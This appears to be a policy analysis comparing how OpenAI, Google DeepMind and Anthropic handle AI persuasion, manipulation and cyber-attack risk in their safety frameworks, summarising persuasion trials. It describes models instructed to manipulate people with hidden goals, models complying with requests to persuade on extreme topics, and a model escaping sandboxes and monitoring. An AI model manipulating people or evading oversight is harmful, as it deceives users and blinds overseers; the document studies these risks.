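| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model only if it rated the model Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to develop it further only at High or lower. While these rules applied, OpenAI published safety findings for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. If it followed them, it rated none of these models above Medium for persuasion at release.

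The gap between Medium and High was very wide. A model could have outperformed most professional campaigners and still been rated only Medium. Testers can compare a model's writing with an op-ed by asking readers for their views before and after reading each text. Comparing a model with a country-wide change agent is much harder, and OpenAI gave no example of one. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them, so it could have fixed this scale without dropping the category.

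OpenAI had also said in 2023 that it chose its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. So it thought then that persuasion could play a part in a catastrophe. Its 2025 framework doesn't explain why it changed its mind.

### OpenAI's two reasons for removing it

OpenAI first argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops a standard for recording where digital content came from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California.

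This is a weak reason for removing persuasion, because OpenAI tracks other risks that also need help from society. Besides testing its own models, OpenAI plans to contribute to pandemic preparedness if a model becomes Critical for biological weapons, and to better cyberdefence policies if one reaches High for cyber attack. Records of where content came from also address only part of the problem. They can help someone recognize a faked video, but they do little for a person who knows they are talking to a chatbot and finds it convincing.

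OpenAI's second argument was that its framework covers only risks that fit a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion does not meet the criteria. OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion fails.

OpenAI most likely removed persuasion because its harms weren't severe enough. OpenAI mentions severe harm in the same sentence, with a footnote to its figures for deaths and economic damage. It also left persuasion off its list of Research Categories. If persuasion had failed only because it was hard to measure or slow to do damage, OpenAI could have put it on that list, as it did with nuclear weapons. This inference isn't certain, because OpenAI has some discretion over what goes on the list.

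If OpenAI removed persuasion because its harms were not severe enough, that is hard to reconcile with the 2023 scale. A model that someone could use to control a nation-state could presumably get thousands of people killed. OpenAI might reply that such a model is unlikely to exist, but its plausibility criterion sets no minimum likelihood.

The remark about societal solutions suggests that persuasion may instead fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, if society can repair the damage. Under the first reading, a critic would have to show that persuasion can lead to enough deaths or economic damage, and under the second, that people could not stop or undo the harm in time.

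### Where OpenAI moved the risk

OpenAI now relies on the Model Spec's ban on political manipulation, its own limits on campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people.

The replacements serve a different purpose from the old category. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model. The Model Spec describes how a model should behave, but a model could follow it in ordinary use and still be dangerously persuasive when used by someone who had bypassed its refusals. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' persuasive and relational capabilities, including their effects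 on emotional well-being, but it names no result that would delay a release.

The measures OpenAI names also mostly concern politics, whereas its 2023 levels covered scams and the extraction of secrets too. Investigators can find a covert influence campaign only after it has begun, and they need to see how people are using the model. If OpenAI released a model's weights, other people could run the model without OpenAI seeing how they used it.

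OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is now one of the Spec's five core values, and models should help users make their own decisions. This is relevant to manipulation, but OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the new text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the strictest principles unchanged.

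The compliance framework of May 2026 put harmful manipulation back on one of OpenAI's lists, for legal purposes and without thresholds.

### Google DeepMind's definition and reasons

Google set its threshold in version 3.0 of its framework. A model reaches the threshold if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this is reasonably likely to result in additional harm at a severe scale.

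The definition differs from OpenAI's old scale in three ways:

- OpenAI rated persuasive skill whatever its use, while Google makes severe harm part of the definition. A model that was brilliant at selling cars might have rated highly with OpenAI, but it would not reach Google's threshold unless its skill carried over to something much more dangerous.
- OpenAI included fixed texts. Google refers to interactions with the model, so a flood of machine-written articles seems to fall outside its wording.
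- Google treats manipulation as a form of misuse, which means that a person has to exploit the model. It deals separately with models that might pursue aims of their own.

Google's threshold includes severe harm, so a model that reaches it can't be called harmless. This also makes the threshold harder to test. Researchers can measure whether a conversation changes what volunteers believe or do, but they must then estimate how much harm the same ability would cause in the world. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*) that the company had developed a new set of tests, including studies with human participants.

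Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the change for Google in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explaining that the new threshold puts into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. Google also says it has worked out specific scenarios for manipulation and its other main risk domains, but the framework does not describe them, so readers can't see how Google expects changed beliefs to lead to severe harm.

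Google therefore explained its decision no better than OpenAI did. Google arguably had less to explain, because adding a risk by mistake wastes some testing, whereas a company that mistakenly removes one may release a dangerous model without noticing. But OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and each extra category takes away some of that attention.

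In version 3.0, Google labelled both manipulation and misalignment "exploratory", but it promised much less on misalignment. It called its misalignment thresholds illustrative and gave no criteria for when the risk was acceptable. It also listed manipulation, but not misalignment, among the severe risks it considered most likely.

In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner, but it did not add one for manipulation. Its framework still has no threshold for a model that could manipulate people on a significant but not severe scale.

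### What each company does with slow harm

Google accepts that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Both points could support leaving manipulation out, but Google uses them only to argue against the costliest protection of a model's weights. It recommends level 2 on RAND's security scale for manipulation, and level 3 or 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research.

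Google reasons similarly about cyber attacks, where automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. In both cases it includes the risk first, then considers how well society could cope.

When OpenAI decides whether to track a risk at all, it considers how quickly the harm would happen and whether people could remedy it. A slow harm that people can remedy fails this test, however large it is. Even if OpenAI accepted everything Google says about manipulation, including that it could cause severe harm, its own rules would still point towards leaving manipulation out of the Tracked Categories.

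For example, someone might use a model to talk millions of parents out of vaccinating their children over two years, after which a measles outbreak kills thousands. The deaths would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But health authorities would have had two years to respond, so OpenAI could say the harm was neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Google could treat vaccination as a high-stakes context, test whether the model can persuade people in this way, and require a safety case before release. The slow pace would affect only how heavily Google guarded the model's weights.

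OpenAI's rule is defensible. When harm builds slowly, a company has time to notice the problem, tighten its usage rules or withdraw the model. It may not have that time if its model helps someone carry out a biological attack. Testing takes time and expertise, so it makes sense to focus it on the risks where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

This case depends on somebody noticing in time. People change their minds for many reasons, so tracing a shift in public opinion to conversations with one model could take a long time. A company that tested for persuasive ability before release would at least know which models to watch. OpenAI could have gained some of this benefit by making persuasion a Research Category.

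Google's reasoning has a weakness too. It cites slow harm as a reason to relax weight security, but keeps its full set of safeguards for release. Slow harm is a better reason to relax the safeguards on a model that Google runs itself, because Google can monitor and change that model. Once someone has stolen the weights, Google can do neither, and only society's defences are left. Thieves may gain little from a manipulative model, but Google does not make that argument.

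This comparison is between Google's reasoning and OpenAI's written test. OpenAI has never said that it ruled persuasion out because the harms are slow. It also left persuasion off the research list, which suggests that the severity of the harms was more likely the reason.

### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic left persuasion out for a different reason, which it gave in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. It believed that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments, though it recognized the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts.

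The same policy included a list for capabilities that could pose serious risks but for which Anthropic could not yet set a threshold or choose safeguards. Anthropic promised to keep assessing these and to decide on thresholds in a later version. The only capability on the list was cyber operations. Persuasion seems to fit the description just as well, and Anthropic did not explain why it put persuasion in a footnote instead.

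Google had the same immature research to work with in September 2025, but set a threshold it was prepared to change. Anthropic's approach avoids promises based on tests that might turn out to be meaningless. But outsiders can't tell when the capability is understood well enough, so they don't know when to expect Anthropic to act. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, still has no threshold for persuasion.

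### The critics and the replies to them

Experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision as soon as it came out. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was neutral. He told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and other institutes, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. OpenAI can answer part of this by saying that its framework is for harm on a mass scale and that it has other safeguards for individual users. The point about authoritarian states is harder to answer, because OpenAI expects society to deal with much of the problem, and a society without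 a free press or independent courts is poorly equipped to do so.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, called the downgrading of deception a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming. He was only partly right about deception, because OpenAI still studies models that deceive their overseers, but his point about models' growing ability does apply to persuading the public. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue, but offered no evidence about its motives.

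Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were getting close to posing them. But OpenAI kept biological weapons and cyber attack as Tracked Categories in the same update, while warning that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. If it had been dropping risks because its models were close to posing them, these would have been obvious ones to drop.

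The best defense of OpenAI in the article came from a safety researcher outside the company, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorized him to comment. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He said the risk was difficult to test before release, and vaguer and more ambivalent than the risk of a chemical attack or cyberattack.

His argument about testing is more specific than anything OpenAI wrote. It would explain why persuasion failed the measurability criterion, but not why OpenAI left it off the research list, which is partly for risks that nobody can yet measure rigorously. His point about ambivalence is true, since people can use the same skill to spread a conspiracy theory or to talk others out of one. But OpenAI also describes its Tracked Categories as dual-use, and expects great benefits from the same biological and cyber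 capabilities that it tests for danger.

Mowshowitz made the most detailed objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered the persuasion category one of the strengths of the 2023 framework, and he accepted that OpenAI could deal with Medium-level persuasion elsewhere. But he did not believe society, even if it had warning and tried to prepare, could cope with a model at the old Critical level, which could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. He also doubted that OpenAI should leave society to deal with the High level.

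He could find only one technical ground for the exclusion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He thought the requirement made some sense, because a company has less need to prevent a problem that people can fix after it starts. But people can fix a problem only if they recognize it and want to fix it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could stop them from wanting to. It could even convince them that it was not especially persuasive. In the vaccination example, health authorities would have two years to act, but this would help little if the parents no longer believed anything the authorities said.

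One reply is that the model would have to persuade nearly everyone who could intervene. Journalists, courts, rival companies and people who had never used the model could notice and demand that OpenAI shut it down. That makes Mowshowitz's scenario less likely in a country with many independent institutions, and even less likely at the levels of persuasion that worried OpenAI in practice. OpenAI also reviews its categories periodically and could restore persuasion if models became much better at it.

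But a review of this kind needs evidence that OpenAI no longer promises to collect at each release. OpenAI also kept Critical thresholds for biological weapons, cyber attack and AI self-improvement in April 2025, even though it said none of its models had reached that level in any category. The remoteness of extreme persuasion therefore does not fully explain why OpenAI treated it differently.

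## Whether the evidence on AI persuasion meets the stated criteria

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, before the largest trials of AI persuasion came out. Those trials leave little doubt that a chatbot can change what people say they believe, often by more than a skilled human can. Researchers have much less evidence on whether such persuasion could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

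### What the persuasion trials found

Most of the trials follow the same plan. A participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chats by text with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rates the statement again. The researchers compare the result with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means the average rating ended up 10 points closer to the model's side than in the control group, not that one person in ten changed sides.

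*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Chatting with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

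The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Giving it personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Another method was to have the model draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that a model combining the best of everything they tried had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

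Many of the same researchers then compared models with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and six models from four companies. The first three were about political opinions.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | The models' lead over them (points) |
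|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the model would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |
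| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and competed for a £1,000 top prize. Even so, no individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average.

The models won mostly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the models only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

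In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, they increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers gave people in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus, about four and a half months after the first, they detected no effect on donations. They had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, and nearly a third of participants in the political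 experiments did not take part, but the models' lead over humans remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout. In their 2025 study they had checked after only a month, when 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Trying to manipulate people and succeeding

These trials count any change of mind, including one that follows from good arguments. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to study manipulation, which they define as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separately measured a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards.

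They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- The first group used no AI. They read a set of cards slanted towards one side.
- The second group talked to a model with a hidden goal. Its instructions told it to win the person over without deceiving them or inventing facts.
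- The third group talked to a model with the same kind of goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency.

Afterwards the researchers asked participants to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or investing part of their bonus. Participants learned only at the end that the petitions, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Instructions to manipulate had a large effect on the model's propensity to do so. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics with those instructions, compared with 8.8% without them. The instructions had much less effect on efficacy. The table shows how many people switched sides among those who initially opposed what the cards or the model argued for.

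| Topic | Slanted cards | Model not told to manipulate | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investment, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards, but the small differences between the two versions could easily be chance. The instructions to manipulate clearly led more people to switch only on supplements. Actions also changed less than beliefs. About 40% of people who discussed a policy with a model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards, and the difference in donations (15% against 12%) could be chance.

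The model was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to persuade them where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting its view.

The comparison with cards has a weakness, because a conversation differs from a card in many ways besides manipulation. For example, the model can answer questions, and a conversation can hold a person's attention for longer. The supplement cards also looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did so poorly on supplements.

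A third measure is whether a model will try to persuade when asked. In August 2025, Kowal and colleagues found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nearly always tried when the topic was merely controversial or a conspiracy theory, and tried less often when it was plainly harmful. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. By February 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models almost never complied on these extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, though Google is the only one of the three companies with a threshold for manipulation.

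A refusal is a safeguard, and OpenAI's tests for Tracked Categories are deliberately designed to measure what a model could do if it didn't refuse. For the same reason, how effectively a model persuades is better evidence of whether persuasion belongs in a framework than its propensity or willingness to try. Propensity and willingness are more useful for judging whether a company's safeguards work.

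### The evidence and OpenAI's criteria

Persuasion meets OpenAI's plausibility criterion, since the vaccination example gives a path from a model to thousands of deaths. The trials support the first step on that path, changing people's beliefs, and also the step from belief to action when the stakes are small. OpenAI sets no minimum likelihood for the remaining steps. It also accepts in its framework that a company may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened, so the lack of a real case does not rule persuasion out.

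The objection that AI persuasion can't be measured was stronger in April 2025 than it is now. Google has since published a method that others can copy, and *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) announced the release of all the materials needed to run it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risk domains, used results from an earlier version of this work. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses the same risk alongside CBRN and cyber attack.

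These tests are awkward to use, though. Akbulut and colleagues found that results on one topic did not reliably predict results on another, and that participants in India often responded differently from those in the UK and US. A company might therefore need to test each new model on thousands of people in several countries. That would not fit well with OpenAI's preference for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases.

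Google's results suggest that the most obvious shortcut, having another model count manipulative tactics in transcripts, is a poor way to judge whether the tactics work. Google's automated judge also agreed with human raters on only 57% of the difficult cases. Counting factual claims looks more promising. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. OpenAI could use such a count as a quick warning sign and run a human trial when it rose. The count would not be enough by itself, because the same group found in earlier research that a model's effects on opinions and on actions can be unrelated.

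OpenAI could therefore now measure persuasive ability fairly well. But its criterion also requires that this ability "closely track" the potential for severe harm, and nobody can check that without knowing how changed opinions lead to such harm.

### From changed opinions to severe harm

The evidence is weakest on severity. A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large a persuasion campaign might have to be. Suppose a model talks to parents who intend to vaccinate, and two in every hundred decide against it. Suppose those parents' children all catch the disease and one in 500 of them dies. The model would need to hold 50 million conversations to cause 2,000 deaths. That number would be lower if the outbreak spread to other children, and higher if a public health campaign changed parents' minds back.

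No trial has come close to testing whether AI can persuade people to do themselves serious harm. Participants gave away pennies, signed petitions and chose between imaginary funds, and ethics rules prevent researchers from going much further. Evidence on this question will have to come from other sources, such as real incidents or detailed threat models.

OpenAI has the same problem with biological weapons, which it tracks anyway by testing for the steps towards an attack. But the later steps of a biological attack are better understood, because a dangerous pathogen can clearly kill people once someone has made and released it. A persuasion campaign has to influence the separate decisions of millions of people, many of whom will hear the opposite from their doctors, friends and newspapers.

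There is a good case that AI has not been shown to change the minds of a whole population for long. The trials paid people to take part, and in the 2026 political experiments the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, most people have no reason to spend that long arguing about politics with a stranger's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) called this a critical bottleneck and suggested that the conditions that make AI most persuasive may be the hardest to reproduce in real life. The number of people who see a message also varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a weaker argument may achieve more if it reaches a much larger audience. Most of the effect fades within months, and in a political contest the other side can use the same models.

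The argument about reach is weaker than it appears, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Someone who controlled a popular chatbot's instructions would already have an audience and could try to persuade the same people repeatedly. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade, or they might add nothing after the first. Nobody has tested this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it among the questions for future research. A lasting effect on a whole population is therefore unproven, but the trials haven't ruled it out.

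### Novelty, speed and remedies

The baseline for the net new criterion is what people could do in 2021. The debaters and canvassers in the 2026 trials are a fair stand-in for the best human persuasion available then, and the models beat them. The lead of four to six points probably matters less than the price. Fifty million conversations of 14 minutes each would take people nearly 12 million hours. At £12 an hour, the rate for the ordinary crowd workers, that would cost about £140 million. A government could have afforded this in 2021 but would have struggled to recruit and manage so many people in secret, and a small extremist group could not have done it.

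Persuasion on this scale is therefore net new for a small group, and the results since April 2025 strengthen that argument. They also suggest that OpenAI alone could do little about such persuasion, since anyone can freely download the small model that became as persuasive as GPT-4o. This is a reason to doubt that a threshold at one company would do much good, but it isn't one of the five criteria.

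The last criterion is that the severe harm be immediate or irremediable. The follow-up surveys are evidence against persuasion meeting this criterion. If most of the change in people's opinions disappears on its own within a year, the change itself is hardly irremediable.

But some decisions need only a brief change of mind. People who gave away part of their bonus did not get it back when their enthusiasm wore off. In a more dangerous case, someone could use a model to convince depositors that their bank was about to fail, and they might all withdraw their money within a day or two. Feeling calmer six months later would not undo the losses. Google's model was most effective on investments, although that test used imaginary funds and small bonuses.

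Two obvious remedies also look weak. Hackenburg and colleagues report that participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. They add that labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Other remedies don't depend on what people believe, such as a central bank lending money to a bank in trouble or a school requiring vaccinations. Slow forms of persuasion therefore fail this criterion, though a few sudden forms could meet it.

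### Which criterion carries the exclusion

OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion rests mainly on severity, as its own wording suggested. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable gives some further support, but only for excluding slow campaigns. The newer trials have weakened two other possible objections, that persuasion cannot be measured and that AI adds nothing new. They have changed little on severity, because showing that models can affect people's donations and investments as well as what they say is only a very small step towards showing severe harm. The September 2026 follow-up strengthened OpenAI's case, because slow harm requires lasting effects.

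On this evidence, OpenAI can reasonably keep persuasion out of its Tracked Categories, but leaving it out of the Research Categories is harder to defend. The evidence lacks a convincing account of how persuasion leads to severe harm, and OpenAI says it uses Research Categories to develop such threat models. A critic who wants persuasion restored to the Tracked Categories would do better to work out one sudden, large-scale scenario in detail, such as the bank run, than to cite another trial in which a model changed people's opinions.

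### Google DeepMind's threshold and the same evidence

Google's threshold has two parts. A model must systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour, and severe harm must be a likely result. The trials provide some evidence for the first part. In the 2026 experiments, the models out-persuaded humans on all ten political issues, and in Google's studies, nearly two-thirds of people who initially disagreed with the model about an investment choice switched sides after talking to it. The evidence is weaker for behaviour and mixed for health. Google gives no figure for "substantially", so an outsider can't say whether a 13-point shift that shrinks to 2 would count.

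It is also unclear whether the most effective kind of persuasion counts as manipulation. Models persuade best when they present many factual claims and arguments, which resembles ordinary debate more than playing on someone's fears. But many of the claims are false, and Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresentation as manipulative when it bypasses informed reasoning. In the 2025 study, telling a model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive, so the falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. If Google applied its researchers' definition strictly, a model could become extremely persuasive by making many claims, most of them true, and still not reach the threshold. Google could avoid this by defining "manipulative capabilities" in the framework, which it has not done.

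The second part of Google's threshold lacks the same evidence as OpenAI's severity criterion. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, where human campaigners would still be at work, so the relevant figure is the models' lead over humans. After five to ten months, that lead was 1.5 points. This may matter in a close election, but nobody has shown that it would cause harm on a severe scale.

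This gap matters less for Google than for OpenAI. Google included manipulation as an exploratory domain without first having to prove that severe harm would follow. The trials justify that decision, but they do not show that any model has reached the threshold. King writes that Google next wants to study deeply held personal beliefs, and models that use audio, video and images or act on a person's behalf. Those studies should give a better idea of how much a model can influence people, but Google will still need another way to estimate how much harm would follow.

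## Cyber attack: a formal threshold at two developers and none in Anthropic's policy

The trials of AI persuasion found changes in opinion, which are far from severe harm. Cyber attack can cause severe harm more directly, because someone who breaks into a power company's computers can do damage without first winning over millions of people. OpenAI has tracked the risk since December 2023, and Google DeepMind has had it in its framework since May 2024. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic described cyber attack as a possible serious risk and promised to work out a threshold later, but its current policy contains neither the threshold nor the promise.

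### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI tracks how well a model can help develop tools for cyber operations and carry out those operations, for attack or defence. Its two thresholds describe rather different dangers.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove the bottlenecks that limit how many operations an attacker can run, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human help; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal |
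| The harm OpenAI fears | So many attacks of existing kinds that defenders can't keep up | A catastrophe caused by one actor who attacks military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, guard against misuse before outside release, guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and contribute to better cyberdefence | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |

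At High, OpenAI is worried that a model could run a great many attacks with very little human work, though defenders would recognize them. At Critical, it is worried about attacks nobody has prepared for. OpenAI considers new flaws and new methods the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce, and they would no longer be scarce if a model could produce them on demand.

OpenAI also lists a danger to itself at the High level. A model able to work alone for long periods and get past sandboxes (sealed test environments) and monitoring could leave OpenAI unable to detect or limit any other risk. This is presumably why a High rating for cyber attack, unlike the other High ratings, calls for protections against misalignment. The break-in at Hugging Face began with this kind of escape from a sandbox.

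OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against misuse are good enough by showing that malicious users can't get the model to help them, that monitors will stop those users before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Limiting access to trusted users is especially useful against cyber risk because defenders want the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-6 Cyber fits this approach.

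### How OpenAI applied its rule to Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a preliminary finding that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI had begun during the model's development to isolate test environments, restrict the model's access to networks and tools, strengthen the encryption of its weights and monitor its actions for signs of misalignment. It also planned to have government agencies and independent safety organizations test Astra's cyber abilities before release. OpenAI compared these measures with its approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

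The framework requires additional safeguards during development both for models that have reached Critical and for those OpenAI forecasts will reach it. OpenAI's August measures were therefore broadly what the framework required. The instruction to halt is part of the Critical threshold, so it seems to apply only once a model has reached that threshold. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

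Under the framework, OpenAI must halt only until it has *specified* adequate safeguards, even if they are not all in place. If it had written down a good enough standard in August, it could have continued training in September without halting. Another passage in the framework partly closes this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development.

On a generous reading, OpenAI complied, because the August controls could serve as the specified standard. On a stricter reading, there was no published standard to meet, because OpenAI had not updated the framework before Astra reached Critical, though it had expected to.

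The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better. A company writes such a rule in advance because, if it sets the standard while a valuable model is in training, it will be tempted to choose one that it already meets. OpenAI may have resisted that temptation, but the framework gives outsiders no way to check.

The threshold still had some effect, because anyone could hold OpenAI's conduct up against a text from April 2025.

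### Google DeepMind's threshold and its faith in defenders

Google has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls this "level 1" but has not defined a level 2, so it has no equivalent of OpenAI's step from High to Critical.

Unlike OpenAI's definition, Google's does not separate a model that advises a human attacker from one that carries out the whole attack, or describe the targets and how well defended they are. It also does not specify who receives the help, although Google's CBRN threshold is about people with low to medium resources. Help for a government's hackers could therefore count under the cyber threshold if it led to enough additional harm.

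When Google added lower thresholds in April 2026, it added none for cyber attack. This is a little surprising, since cyber attacks often cause serious harm well short of catastrophe. A model that helped criminals shut down dozens of hospitals for a week might do significant damage without reaching Google's threshold.

Google's alert threshold gives it some earlier warning. When a model reaches that threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the full threshold and prepares a response. If Google concludes that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, it may adjust the alert threshold instead of adding safeguards. That is sensible if the alert threshold was too low, but it also means that an alert doesn't oblige Google to add safeguards.

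Google recommends the same protection against theft, "security level 2+", for models at the cyber and CBRN thresholds, but for nearly opposite reasons:

- For CBRN weapons, Google thinks defences are hard to build, so a stolen model could be very damaging. But the people who would gain most from the model probably lack the skill to steal it.
- For cyber attack, Google thinks that well-resourced states might want to steal the model. But automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage afterwards, so stronger security is probably not worth what it would cost in innovation.

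Level 2+ starts from RAND's level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, a team that looks for insider threats, and staff who can respond to an incident at any hour. They are not meant to keep out the most capable governments. Google in effect accepts that a determined state might steal a model that is very good at cyber attack, and relies on everyone else's defences to limit the harm.

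This argument has some merit. A company can use a capable model to find and fix flaws in its own software before an attacker finds them. If defenders have models as good as the stolen one, the thief may gain little.

But a repair helps only those who install it. Hospitals, factories and utilities often depend on old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off, and an attacker needs only one way in. Google also describes the adaptation as a response to the theft, so someone has to notice the theft first. A criminal gang that used a stolen model on thousands of companies would soon attract attention, but an intelligence agency might use it on a few targets and stay hidden for years. Google's argument is therefore weakest for theft by states, which is the kind of theft it expects.

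The argument concerns only theft, and Google's usual release safeguards still apply. When deciding how strong those safeguards must be, Google may consider how often people have tried to misuse such models and how much harm followed. Frequent attacks would require stronger safeguards.

### How cyber attack disappeared from Anthropic's policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed only one capability as still under study, "Cyber Operations". Anthropic described it as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering chains of unknown flaws, developing complex malware or running large, hard-to-detect intrusions. The entry probably dates from October 2024, because Anthropic mentions no change to it in its notes on the two versions in between.

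Anthropic promised to consult experts on how models could both increase and reduce cyber threats. It would run specialized tests, before or after release, and hoped to publish updates about every six months. It would also consider giving different users different levels of access, or releasing a model in phases.

In the same document, Anthropic justified waiting by saying that by the time models had these abilities, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities. In the entry on CBRN weapons, by contrast, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" and set a threshold.

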